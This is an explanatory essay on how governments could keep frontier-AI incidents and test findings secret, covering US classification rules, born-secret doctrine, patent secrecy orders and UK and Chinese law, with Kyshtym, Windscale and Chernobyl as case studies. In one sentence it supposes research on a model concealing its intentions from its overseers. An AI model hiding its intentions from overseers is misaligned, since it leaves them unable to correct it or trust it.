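# National-security secrecy over frontier AI incidents and findings

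## How an AI incident or finding becomes a state secret

Under national-security secrecy, a government withholds information on the ground that releasing it would help an enemy or damage the country. Governments developed the rules for weapons, codes and spies, and now have reason to apply them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. Classification, confidential partnerships and defence contracts could keep serious AI accidents and alarming test results from the public and from other states. Something similar happened in 2026, when at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) privately told US officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. The officials worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping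 agency, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the secret held for months and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Officials had a serious reason for discretion, since they feared that China would steal the results. But during those months, almost nobody outside a small circle could prepare for the danger or judge how well the government was handling it.

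### What there is to hide, and from whom

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or another hazardous technology, caused harm or nearly did, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's network. A finding is something learned through testing or research, without any harmful event, such as a dangerous capability or a weakness in encryption. A laboratory result showing that the agent could shut down the network would be a finding.

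Incidents tend to leave witnesses and evidence that no government controls, such as patients, engineers, insurers or a network that stopped working. A finding may exist only in one company's files, so it is much easier to hide. It is also often more dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of a new way to break encryption gives an attacker most of what they need. There is therefore usually a stronger case for keeping findings secret, and also more opportunity to abuse that secrecy.

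Ortega (2025) draws the line differently. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. A worrying discovery about a released model could then be an incident even though nobody was harmed. This definition is sensible for a reporting duty, which ought to catch near misses and early warnings, but it doesn't distinguish incidents that have victims with a claim to know from those that don't, which is important for decisions about secrecy.

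Information can also be secret from some people and open to others. Three audiences matter here.

- **The public**, which includes journalists, customers and independent researchers.
- **Legislators and courts.** Officials can brief members of Congress behind closed doors, but the members cannot repeat what they hear. In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, its power to withhold evidence on national-security grounds.
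- **Foreign states.** A government may tell its allies and keep its rivals in the dark.

Confidential disclosure means telling selected governments or officials about an incident or finding without telling the public. As a result, an allied intelligence service may know about a dangerous model while voters in the country that built it do not, and a rival may learn through espionage what both governments still keep from their own people.

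Much of this silence occurs without state involvement. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the public, policymakers and outside auditors already can't see the dangers of unreleased models, because companies keep those models to themselves. It also accepts that the models need protection from thieves. When the government adds its own secrecy, the main change is that the company may lose the choice to speak.

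### Classification by executive order

Classification is a government's formal decision to restrict information to cleared people who need it. In the United States, the main rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed and which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees. The order is still in force, as far as the public record shows. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press names it as the governing order in *Exemption 1*, and no replacement had come to light by early December 2026. The AI guidance that ISOO issued in March 2026 (ISOO, 2026) concerns how agencies may use AI tools with information that is already sensitive.

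An official can classify a piece of information only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority". The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and other officials whom the President designates have it, and some of them can delegate it in writing.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
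3. The information fits at least one of eight categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The categories of information that can be classified include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. They also include the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Almost any alarming finding about a frontier model would probably fit at least one of them. The damage test is also loose, since an official has to describe a plausible harm but need not prove it. The main limit on classifying AI companies' findings is the requirement that the government own, produce or control the information, because private companies build frontier models and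 run most of the tests.

The classification level depends on the expected damage: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it open. The official must also set a date or event for release. If no earlier date is possible, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years is a very long time in AI. An incident that an agency classified in 2026 might become public in 2036, too late to inform any agreement that states negotiated in response.

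Classification also blocks the usual way outsiders get government records. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's first exemption lets agencies withhold classified material.

### Section 1.7: the ban on hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of the order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not do so to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Because the rule covers organisations, an agency that classified an AI test result to spare a company embarrassment would break it, just as it would if it were sparing itself.

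Enforcement is weak, partly because the ban depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. A report on a real blunder will usually contain some detail whose release would also do damage, and an official can cite that detail as the reason for secrecy. The order lets "authorized holders", the people already allowed to see the information, challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel, and it protects them from retribution. A victim or an outside researcher cannot use this procedure, and will often not know that there is anything to challenge.

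Outsiders have one narrow way to challenge classification, because the public-records exemption applies only to material that is "in fact properly classified". A judge can in principle ask whether an agency followed the order, but in practice judges give great weight to the agency's own sworn explanation. The order also provides for sanctions against officials who classify improperly, but public examples of anyone being sanctioned are very hard to find. J. William Leonard, who had run ISOO, filed a formal complaint in 2011 over an NSA document that he considered plainly harmless and that the government had used in a leak prosecution. ISOO found no violation. Congress recognised the wider problem in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which had inspectors general review their agencies' practice but gave the public no new right to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified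 Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers both the act and the order. Section 1.7 is therefore mostly an internal norm, which a cleared engineer who objects can usefully cite but which would probably not stop a determined agency.

Section 1.7 also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This protects a great deal of AI research, such as a paper on why neural networks generalise. The protection weakens as governments come to regard frontier models as strategic assets, because more research then looks clearly related to national security. Readers may disagree, for example, about whether a study of how a model conceals its intentions from its overseers is basic science or describes a military vulnerability.

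### Restricted Data: secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear-weapons information is Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces or owns it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. A student who worked out a bomb design alone would be holding Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* contrasts this with ordinary classified information, which is open until the government acts. Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

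Zhang and Henderson think that the doctrine may well cover AI. A model's answer that explained how to build a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if the model had put it together only from public sources. If anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the weights themselves might be born secret, because the developer cannot reliably stop users from extracting what is in them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be born secret. If a model explains how to design a nuclear bomb during a safety test, the company may have created a secret that its own testers have no permission to read.

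It is unclear whether the doctrine would survive a constitutional challenge. A federal judge relied on it in 1979 to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before it could reach the Supreme Court, which has never ruled on the point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, recounts this history and treats the nuclear and patent secrecy laws as precedents for restricting dangerous AI research. Support for such laws therefore comes partly from people who think certain AI methods are too dangerous to spread, and not only from officials who want to hide things.

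The doctrine currently covers only nuclear matters. A model that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid produces no Restricted Data, and Congress would have to pass a new law to change that.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A secrecy order is a US government order forbidding an inventor to publish or disclose the contents of a patent application. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (now in the US Code as *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*) allows such orders even when the government has no property interest in the invention. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publication might harm national security, the Commissioner shows the application to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would do harm, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. In peacetime an order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed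 each year by affirming that it is still needed. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but an inventor who publishes anyway can lose both the application and any claim to compensation.

*Agency Information Collection Activities* (US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), 2025) describes three types of secrecy order, which differ in severity. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful export of the technical data and otherwise allows as much use of the data as possible. Another requires the inventor to handle the application like any other classified material. The third is a general order for cases that the other two do not fit.

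The government has been issuing more invention secrecy orders. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table maintained by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), shows 356 new orders in fiscal year 2024, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored most of that year's new orders, and the NSA sponsored only two. None of the 2024 orders applied to private inventors, compared with 25 orders in 2023. FAS has called orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private person's speech in advance. Its account of fiscal year 2018 also noted that the government had not released the criteria it was using, so outsiders cannot tell how many orders concern AI. Compensation can be modest. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* records that two inventors who sued over a secrecy order accepted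 $63,000 from the government in 2015.

This route is probably minor for AI incidents and findings. A test result is not an invention, and a company can keep a valuable method as a trade secret and never file for a patent. The act would matter if a company tried to patent, say, a new codebreaking technique.

### Contracts, clearances and voluntary agreements

A security clearance is government permission to see classified information, and it comes with a nondisclosure agreement that binds the signer for life. A researcher at an AI company who learns something alarming on a classified project cannot take it to an uncleared colleague on the safety team or an uncleared board member. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering a clearance requirement for sensitive cryptography work with AI, which may deepen this division between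 cleared and uncleared staff.

Work done under a defence contract is "produced for" the government, so it meets the ownership condition for classification. Under Executive Order 13526, a contractor's employee who believes that new information requires classification must protect it as if it were already classified and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Many Pentagon contracts also forbid the company to release any information about the contract, even if unclassified, without written approval, with exceptions for fundamental research and information that is already public.

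Voluntary agreements are the loosest of these arrangements and, for frontier models, perhaps the most important. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack capabilities, and assigned the NSA director to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which seem meant largely to keep officials from leaking a company's property but could also bind the developers, depending on terms the public has not seen. Semafor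 reported that the White House does not plan to publish the details of the framework.

A company that breaks an agreement of this kind risks a lawsuit or the loss of a valuable relationship, rather than the prison sentence that can follow a leak of classified information. Those risks may be enough to deter a company that also wants government contracts. Public-records law also exempts confidential commercial information, so a journalist cannot obtain what a company shared in confidence just because an agency holds a copy.

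### One test result in three settings

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that the model can plan and carry out an attack on a water utility's control systems without human help. This is a finding rather than an incident, because no utility has been harmed. Whether it can become a state secret depends mostly on who the company was working for when it ran the test.

| Route | Company alone | Testing agreement | Defence contract |
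|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | No | Yes for the government's own results; doubtful for the company's | Yes |
| Restricted Data | Only for nuclear-weapons information | Only for nuclear-weapons information | Only for nuclear-weapons information |
| Secrecy order | Only if the company applies for a patent | Only if the company applies for a patent | Only if the company applies for a patent |
| Contract and clearance terms | No | Only for staff who receive classified results | Yes |
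| Confidentiality agreement | No | Yes, as far as its terms go | Usually part of the contract |

A company working alone can publish its result, tell only the makers of the control systems so that they can fix the flaws, or tell no one. If it reports the result to CAISI, the agency can classify its own analysis, such as a list of the utilities most at risk. The company's original result stays outside the order, which defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. Officials can still ask for silence or restraint, as they did when they asked the AI companies to pause their encryption work. That request had no legal force, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of the companies complied.

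Under a testing agreement, the company and the government may each test the same capability and get their own result. The government's testers run the model through a classified benchmark, and the government can classify their result because it produced it. If officials then share that result with cleared employees of the company, the company can probably still legally publish what it found by itself. But a publication that confirmed or hinted at the government's result could expose those employees to prosecution, so a cautious lawyer would advise saying nothing. Secrecy also has a real benefit, because government testers may know which water systems are actually vulnerable and could hardly use that knowledge in the test without some promise of it.

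The outcome is simplest under a defence contract. If a company finds a capability while testing a model for the Pentagon, an official can classify the result at once, and the company must protect it even before then if its staff believe it needs classification. The case is harder if the company also finds the capability in its commercial model, on its own time and money. The contract should not cover that discovery, but the two models may share nearly all their weights, in which case a public warning about one would reveal a capability of the other. The company would then have both a legal and a commercial reason to stay quiet, and customers of the commercial model could not tell which one explained its silence.

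### British and Chinese law

In Britain the markings "Official", "Secret" and "Top Secret" are administrative policy, and the criminal law does not depend on them. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to disclose information on defence, international relations or intelligence without authority if the disclosure is damaging. For members of the intelligence services, unauthorised disclosure is a crime even if it does no damage. The act also covers people who receive such information from an official in confidence, which could include an AI company given a government test result. It has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002, and no British statute has an equivalent of section 1.7. A company that tests its own model for its own purposes is largely outside the 1989 act. The National Security Act 2023 is broader in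 one respect, because it protects information to which one would reasonably expect the state to restrict access, even if the state does not own it. But the 2023 act is aimed at spying, and disclosing such information is an offence under it only if the disclosure has a purpose prejudicial to the country and a link to a foreign power. It would not ordinarily apply to a company that published a safety warning. The authorities can also forbid publication of a patent application, as in the United States.

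Under Chinese law, information can be a state secret because of its subject matter, even if the state neither owns nor produced it. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which took effect in May 2024, covers defence, foreign affairs, science and technology, economic and social development, and any other matter that the state secrecy authority designates. Companies and ordinary citizens must keep these secrets. The revision added a category of "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but whose leak would have adverse effects. Implementing regulations forbid officials to designate as secret what other laws require them to publish, but the secrecy authorities, rather than independent courts, settle disputes about what counts as a secret. Until 2005, China treated the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets. Rules on software flaws that took effect in 2021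 suggest how the state might handle an AI finding. Suppliers must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. The rules help the people who can fix a flaw learn of it quickly, but the Chinese state also learns of it early, while foreign governments may have to wait until it is public.

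## Two nuclear accidents of 1957: Kyshtym and Windscale

In autumn 1957, two plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons had serious accidents. On 29 September, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Mayak plant in the southern Urals. On 10 October, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, discovered that one of their reactors was on fire. The Soviet government concealed its accident for almost 32 years. US intelligence heard of it within months but kept its reports secret for nearly twenty years. Britain announced the Windscale fire within days but withheld the full report of its inquiry until 1988, largely because it feared how the US Congress would react.

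### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak was in one of ten closed cities that did not appear on Soviet maps, according to the CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel*. The accident was therefore named after a nearby town, Kyshtym. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself. Mayak kept this waste in underground steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres each, cooled by heat exchangers, according to Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*. When the cooling failed on one tank, the liquid boiled off and left dry nitrate and acetate salts, which exploded. The explosion was chemical rather than nuclear, like one at a fertiliser store, and had the force of tens of tonnes of TNT.

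The tank released about 20 million curies (740 petabecquerels) of radioactivity, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. Roughly nine-tenths fell close to the tank. The wind carried the rest north-east, contaminating a strip about 300 km long. In *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) count only the part carried by the wind, about 2 million curies.

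According to *The Kyshtym Explosion*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, the authorities evacuated three of the most contaminated villages within ten days and four more by the end of 1958. Resettlement was expensive, so elsewhere they sent monitors to buy and destroy produce that was too radioactive. In all, they moved about 10,200 people, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. People in the worst-hit villages had by then received external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, the upper end of which can cause radiation sickness.

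Local people had seen a glow in the sky. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) cites a Chelyabinsk newspaper article that explained it as an aurora. Mayak also kept secret the liquid waste it discharged into the Techa River between 1949 and 1959. Shishkina and colleagues report that these discharges exposed more than 30,000 people in villages along the river. Outsiders who later investigated the 1957 explosion had trouble telling it apart from the discharges.

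### What US intelligence heard

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a report of an accident by May 1958. Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair were independently saying that an atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province was common knowledge at home. Most of them believed that several score people had died. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civil reactors, later collected this and other CIA reports in a file now public as the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. A report of March 1959 described food shops closing in a nearby town and public anger at a few leading citizens who wore radiation counters that ordinary people could not get. In 1961 an informant described burned villages whose inhabitants could take only the clothes they were wearing.

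The Soviet Union failed to hide the accident from its main rival, while many of the people living on contaminated land still had no explanation. But the CIA's information was vague and inconsistent. Its informants dated the accident to either the winter of 1957 or the spring of 1958, and one informant could not say whether the blast was nuclear or chemical. Nobody quoted in the released reports from those years identified a waste tank as the source. Rabl writes that informants and spy photographs had given the CIA a clear understanding of the accident by 1960. That seems too strong on this evidence, although the agency has withheld other documents.

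Rumours had also reached the press. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident", and an Austrian newspaper followed in 1959, according to *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a study from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. No government confirmed the story, and it went no further for years.

### From Medvedev's article to the Soviet admission

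Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in London, made the Kyshtym accident widely known in November 1976. Medvedev (1976) mentioned it almost in passing in *Two decades of dissidence*, while explaining to *New Scientist* readers why Soviet physicists had fallen out with Nikita Khrushchev. One reason, he wrote, was that buried nuclear waste had overheated and erupted like a volcano. He added that hundreds had died and that officials had evacuated many places only after people showed symptoms of radiation sickness. He got the year and the nearby town wrong, but he was right that stored waste had overheated and exploded.

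Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, called Medvedev's story "a figment of the imagination". Medvedev wrote a book in reply, and Patterson's (1979) review of it describes how Medvedev set out to prove his account. In the late 1960s, Soviet censors had begun to let biologists publish research from the contaminated zone if they presented it as deliberate experiments in unnamed places. Medvedev knew some of the biologists' names and collected their papers. The contamination they described covered whole lakes and forests, far more than any responsible scientist would cause on purpose, and the plants and animals indicated that the sites were in the Urals.

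The Critical Mass Energy Project, a US citizens' group critical of nuclear power, requested the CIA's files under the Freedom of Information Act. In November 1977 the agency released 14 documents, three of which were press items, and withheld 15. The NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported at the time that group members accused the agency of nearly twenty years of silence. The Soviet government still admitted nothing. When a US team on a nuclear safety exchange showed its Soviet hosts a *New York Times* article about the accident, they replied that they knew of no such accident and that their agencies ran only peaceful power plants.

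The Soviet government acknowledged the accident in June 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Boris Nikipelov, a deputy minister responsible for military nuclear programmes, confirmed a chemical explosion, a release of 2 million curies and the evacuation of more than 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Tass, the official news agency, said that there had been no casualties and that the accident had been kept secret because the plant was military. There is still no reliable death toll. Medvedev's figure of hundreds of deaths was based on hearsay, and the official figure of zero is hard to believe if it includes deaths from long-term illness, given the radiation doses.

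The military argument for secrecy had some merit, because a foreign analyst who knew the amount and type of waste at Mayak could have estimated how much plutonium it was making. But the authorities could have warned villagers about their food and water without publishing those figures.

### Did US agencies protect their own nuclear industry?

Rabl states as fact that US officials kept the documents from the public to protect the image of the new nuclear industry. He adds that they wanted to avoid questions about Hanford, the Washington State plant that made plutonium for US weapons and stored similar waste.

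The best evidence that domestic nuclear politics was a reason for the CIA's silence, at least in 1978, is its secret October memorandum *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978). A panel of advisers had suggested releasing an unclassified account, but officials recommended against it, citing the "intense debate" in the United States over nuclear safety and waste storage and the danger that the CIA would "get caught in the middle".

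The Energy Department had a more direct interest. In January 1978 its under secretary, Dale Myers, replied to an inquiry from Morris Udall, chair of the House committee on interior affairs, that the department had known of the accident for some time. He wrote that there was no basis for blaming it on mismanaged waste, and that the department's safety analysts had been unable to conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. Four years later Soran and Stillman, working at the department's request, noted that the allegations bore "heavily on the whole question of nuclear waste disposal in the US". They rejected a waste-tank explosion and blamed years of careless pollution, including acid rain and the discharges into the Techa. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) points out that records released after the Soviet collapse showed Medvedev had been much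 closer to the truth.

There are good reasons to doubt the full claim, however. The 1978 memorandum cannot explain why the CIA said nothing in 1958. The people who wrote it also thought a waste explosion was "scientifically incredible", and the proposed release was meant to correct stories they considered exaggerated. Such an account would have reassured the public about nuclear waste, so by blocking it they were protecting the CIA from a quarrel more than they were protecting the industry. Government scientists were also divided. In 1979 researchers at Oak Ridge, another federal nuclear laboratory, reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers and agreed with Medvedev that a vast contaminated area existed.

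In 1977 the CIA said it had withheld the material because it was properly classified and because the agency had a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. This explanation is plausible. Some of the reports contain personal details that could have led the Soviet police to an informant. The agency was also photographing Soviet atomic sites from the air, and a CIA officer recalls in the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* that a secret atomic city in Siberia was a prime target in 1957. Doubt about the facts was another reason to wait, and intelligence agencies do not ordinarily publish what they learn.

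The documents support a weaker claim than Rabl's. By the late 1970s, US officials were weighing the effect on the domestic nuclear debate, and the Energy Department was defending its own practices. But the released reports from 1958 to 1961 are raw accounts from informants and contain no explanation for the secrecy, so it remains unproven that the CIA initially kept quiet to protect the industry.

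The episode still shows why a rival that detects an accident may not expose it. Speaking out can endanger its sources and prompt awkward questions about its own plants. Both reasons could apply to AI. An intelligence service might learn of a serious incident at a foreign AI company by spying on the company's network, and companies in its own country might be running similar models.

### What the silence about Kyshtym cost

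The villagers suffered most. They lived on contaminated land for months, and some stayed permanently. Medvedev wrote that doctors did not know how to measure patients' doses or treat the stages of radiation sickness, and that no laboratory in the country could routinely check for chromosome damage. He blamed this mainly on the earlier suppression of genetics, but secrecy probably made it worse, because doctors are less likely to look for signs of radiation sickness if they don't know a patient has been exposed. Villagers whom the state never resettled have been suing the Russian government since the early 2000s, with little success.

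Soviet secrecy deprived other countries of a warning about waste tanks. By 1964 Hanford had 149 single-shell tanks for radioactive waste. As late as 1978 the Energy Department told Congress that it could not conceive of the kind of accident that had happened at Mayak 21 years earlier. The CIA reports alone would not have corrected that view, since they did not establish the cause. Only the Soviet Union could have explained that a cooling failure had let nitrate waste dry out and explode. In 1990, the year after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the department to identify any Hanford tanks that might release waste because of rising temperature or pressure.

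US secrecy also left the country's safety regulators poorly informed. In 1978, when an NRC commissioner asked about the accident, the staff asked the Energy Department, which sent a memorandum on Medvedev's article, the letter to Udall and the CIA reports that Critical Mass had already obtained.

### The Windscale fire

Windscale's two reactors, known as piles, were large blocks of graphite that held uranium fuel. Fans blew air through them to cool them. Neutrons from the fuel gradually knocked carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, which stored energy in the graphite. Operators had to release this energy from time to time by heating the pile. During one such release in October 1957, they heated the pile a second time because they thought parts of it were cooling too soon. Fuel overheated and caught fire, and the instruments did not show how serious the situation was. The operators put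 the fire out with water on 11 October.

About 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131 (roughly 49,000 curies) escaped through the chimney, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. Iodine-131 settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid, where it can cause cancer, especially in children. Monitoring teams soon found it in local milk. The authorities then banned milk from about 200 square miles, and farmers destroyed roughly a month's production, which significantly reduced children's doses, as *Airborne Radioiodine* reports. A ban like this works only if farmers and parents know about it, so the government could not have protected people properly while hiding the fire.

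### Macmillan and the Penney report

Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the inquiry and reported on 26 October. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, had just returned from Washington, where President Dwight Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to restore nuclear cooperation with Britain, most of which it had ended in 1946. Doing so would require amending the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear-weapons information Restricted Data. Macmillan wrote in his diary that Penney's report was scrupulously honest, but that publishing it as it stood might endanger Eisenhower's proposal.

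Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report on the Windscale fire. On 8 November the government published a White Paper with a summary of the findings and an assessment by the Medical Research Council of the risk to health. It was fairly candid about the causes, blaming inadequate instruments and errors of judgement by the operating staff, and tracing those errors to weaknesses of organisation. But it left out most of the evidence for these conclusions. The full report recorded, for example, that the physicist in charge had no operating manual with a section on releasing the stored energy. Readers of the summary could not learn how little written guidance staff had for this dangerous procedure.

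Macmillan's decision had a reasonable defence. The piles were military plants, and Penney's committee had considered whether the fire might have begun in a lithium-magnesium cartridge, which Windscale used to make tritium for hydrogen bombs. Britain had reason to keep that from the Soviet Union. The public already knew about the fire and the milk, so its immediate safety did not depend on the full text. Macmillan also set up further committees under Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrial chemist, to examine the Atomic Energy Authority's organisation and safety arrangements, and the government published their reports. But the military argument justified removing only some passages, not withholding criticism of the Authority's management, and Macmillan's diary shows that he was thinking of Congress when he made the decision.

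Congress amended the act, as Macmillan had wanted, and the two governments signed a defence agreement on atomic energy in July 1958. Nobody can say whether the full report would have changed any votes. A government may hide an accident to protect a partnership with an ally, and in this case the ally's own legislators were among those it wanted to keep uninformed. They were deciding whether to trust Britain with nuclear secrets, so evidence of how Britain ran its reactors was plainly relevant. A country that depends on an ally for access to frontier models would have a similar reason to play down a serious failure in its own handling of them.

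### The 1988 release

The full report became public in January 1988 under the rule that opened most British government records after 30 years. It confirmed the White Paper's main conclusions and supplied the missing detail. The government files released with it showed the political reasons for withholding the report. Macmillan's file on the accident, *PREM 11/2156* (Prime Minister's Office, 1957), is headed "Tube Alloys", the wartime code name for Britain's atomic bomb project.

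The release was incomplete. Margaret Thatcher, then Prime Minister, told Parliament that the papers were open except for "a limited number" withheld under the Public Records Act (Hansard, 1988). Three days later she declined to list the papers still closed (Hansard). A year after that, the Foreign Office would not say whether it had withheld papers on the background to the 1958 agreement (Hansard, 1989). Even the nine-page Downing Street file on how to handle the release stayed closed until 2016 (Prime Minister's Office, *Release of 30 year old records about the Windscale fire in 1957*, 2016).

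Withholding the report probably did little direct harm to health, because the milk ban did not depend on it. Some children received thyroid doses above 100 milligrays, but studies with data up to 2020 found no statistically significant increase in thyroid cancer in the most exposed group. Secrecy about weapons materials is harder to excuse. The pile was also making polonium-210, a highly toxic substance used in bomb triggers, and some of it escaped in the fire. The polonium release drew wide public attention only in 1983, when the researcher John Urquhart wrote about it. Official scientists then revised their estimate of the health effects.

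The effect of secrecy on safety elsewhere is less clear. *Scientific justifications for the political decision-making on environmental remediation* describes Windscale as perhaps the closest precedent for the contamination around Fukushima in 2011, but little known even to Japanese technical experts. British secrecy may explain some of this, but probably not much. Windscale's scientists presented their measurements of the contaminated district at a United Nations conference in 1958, and the full Penney report had been public for 23 years when Fukushima's reactors failed.

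## Chernobyl and the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government at first told the world nothing, as it had after the 1957 explosion near Kyshtym. But this time the wind carried radioactivity across several borders, and Sweden detected it within two days. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could harm their neighbours. Secrecy had also contributed to the accident, because the people running the reactor did not know what its designers had learned from earlier failures.

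### What the designers knew before 1986

The most useful official account of the causes is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. It comes from a group of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The report reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that had examined the reactor's design documents.

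Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. In any reactor, uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and these neutrons split more atoms. The RBMK used graphite to slow the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. Water carried the heat away and also absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and make still more steam. Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorbed neutrons.

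The control rods had a flaw that, under certain conditions, could cause the emergency shutdown system to make the reactor run out of control. Below each rod's absorbing section hung a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel when operators raised the rod. The graphite was shorter than the reactor core, so 1.25 metres of water remained beneath it when the rod was fully raised. If operators lowered the rods from this position to shut the reactor down, the graphite first pushed out this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, too slow to make up for this.

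An accident on 30 November 1975 had already exposed some of these weaknesses. A fuel channel failed at the Leningrad plant, the first to use RBMKs, and radioactivity escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But a commission that the responsible ministry set up afterwards asked for urgent work on the shutdown system, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted to add a faster one. Both probably doubted that the defect fully explained the accident. The Soviet commission concluded that the people in charge of operating other RBMKs never learned the real causes.

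Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that his plant had not known of the Leningrad accident. His remark is in *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), translated by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Bryukhanov had a strong motive to claim ignorance, but the IAEA advisers also found that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

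Engineers discovered the flaw in the rods in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and on Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. This time the chief designer did write to the other plants. He promised to change the design and to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. He did neither, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The proposed limit would not have been strict enough anyway. Specialists seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, so poor follow-up explains more of this failure than secrecy does.

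Some secrecy about the RBMK had a military reason. The design grew out of reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and the ministry responsible for it also ran the weapons programme. Until 1984, the body that supervised nuclear safety was part of the same ministry. But the reactor operators, who most needed a warning about the control rods, could have been given one that revealed nothing about weapons.

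On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell unexpectedly, and they withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again. This broke a rule, but they did not know its main safety purpose and had no convenient way to check whether they were complying. At 01:23:40 they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Power surged within seconds and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive, although the exact trigger may never be known. They also strongly criticised the operators for improvising changes to the test.

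### From the explosion to the announcement

The Soviet government was silent for almost three days, partly because its own first information was wrong.

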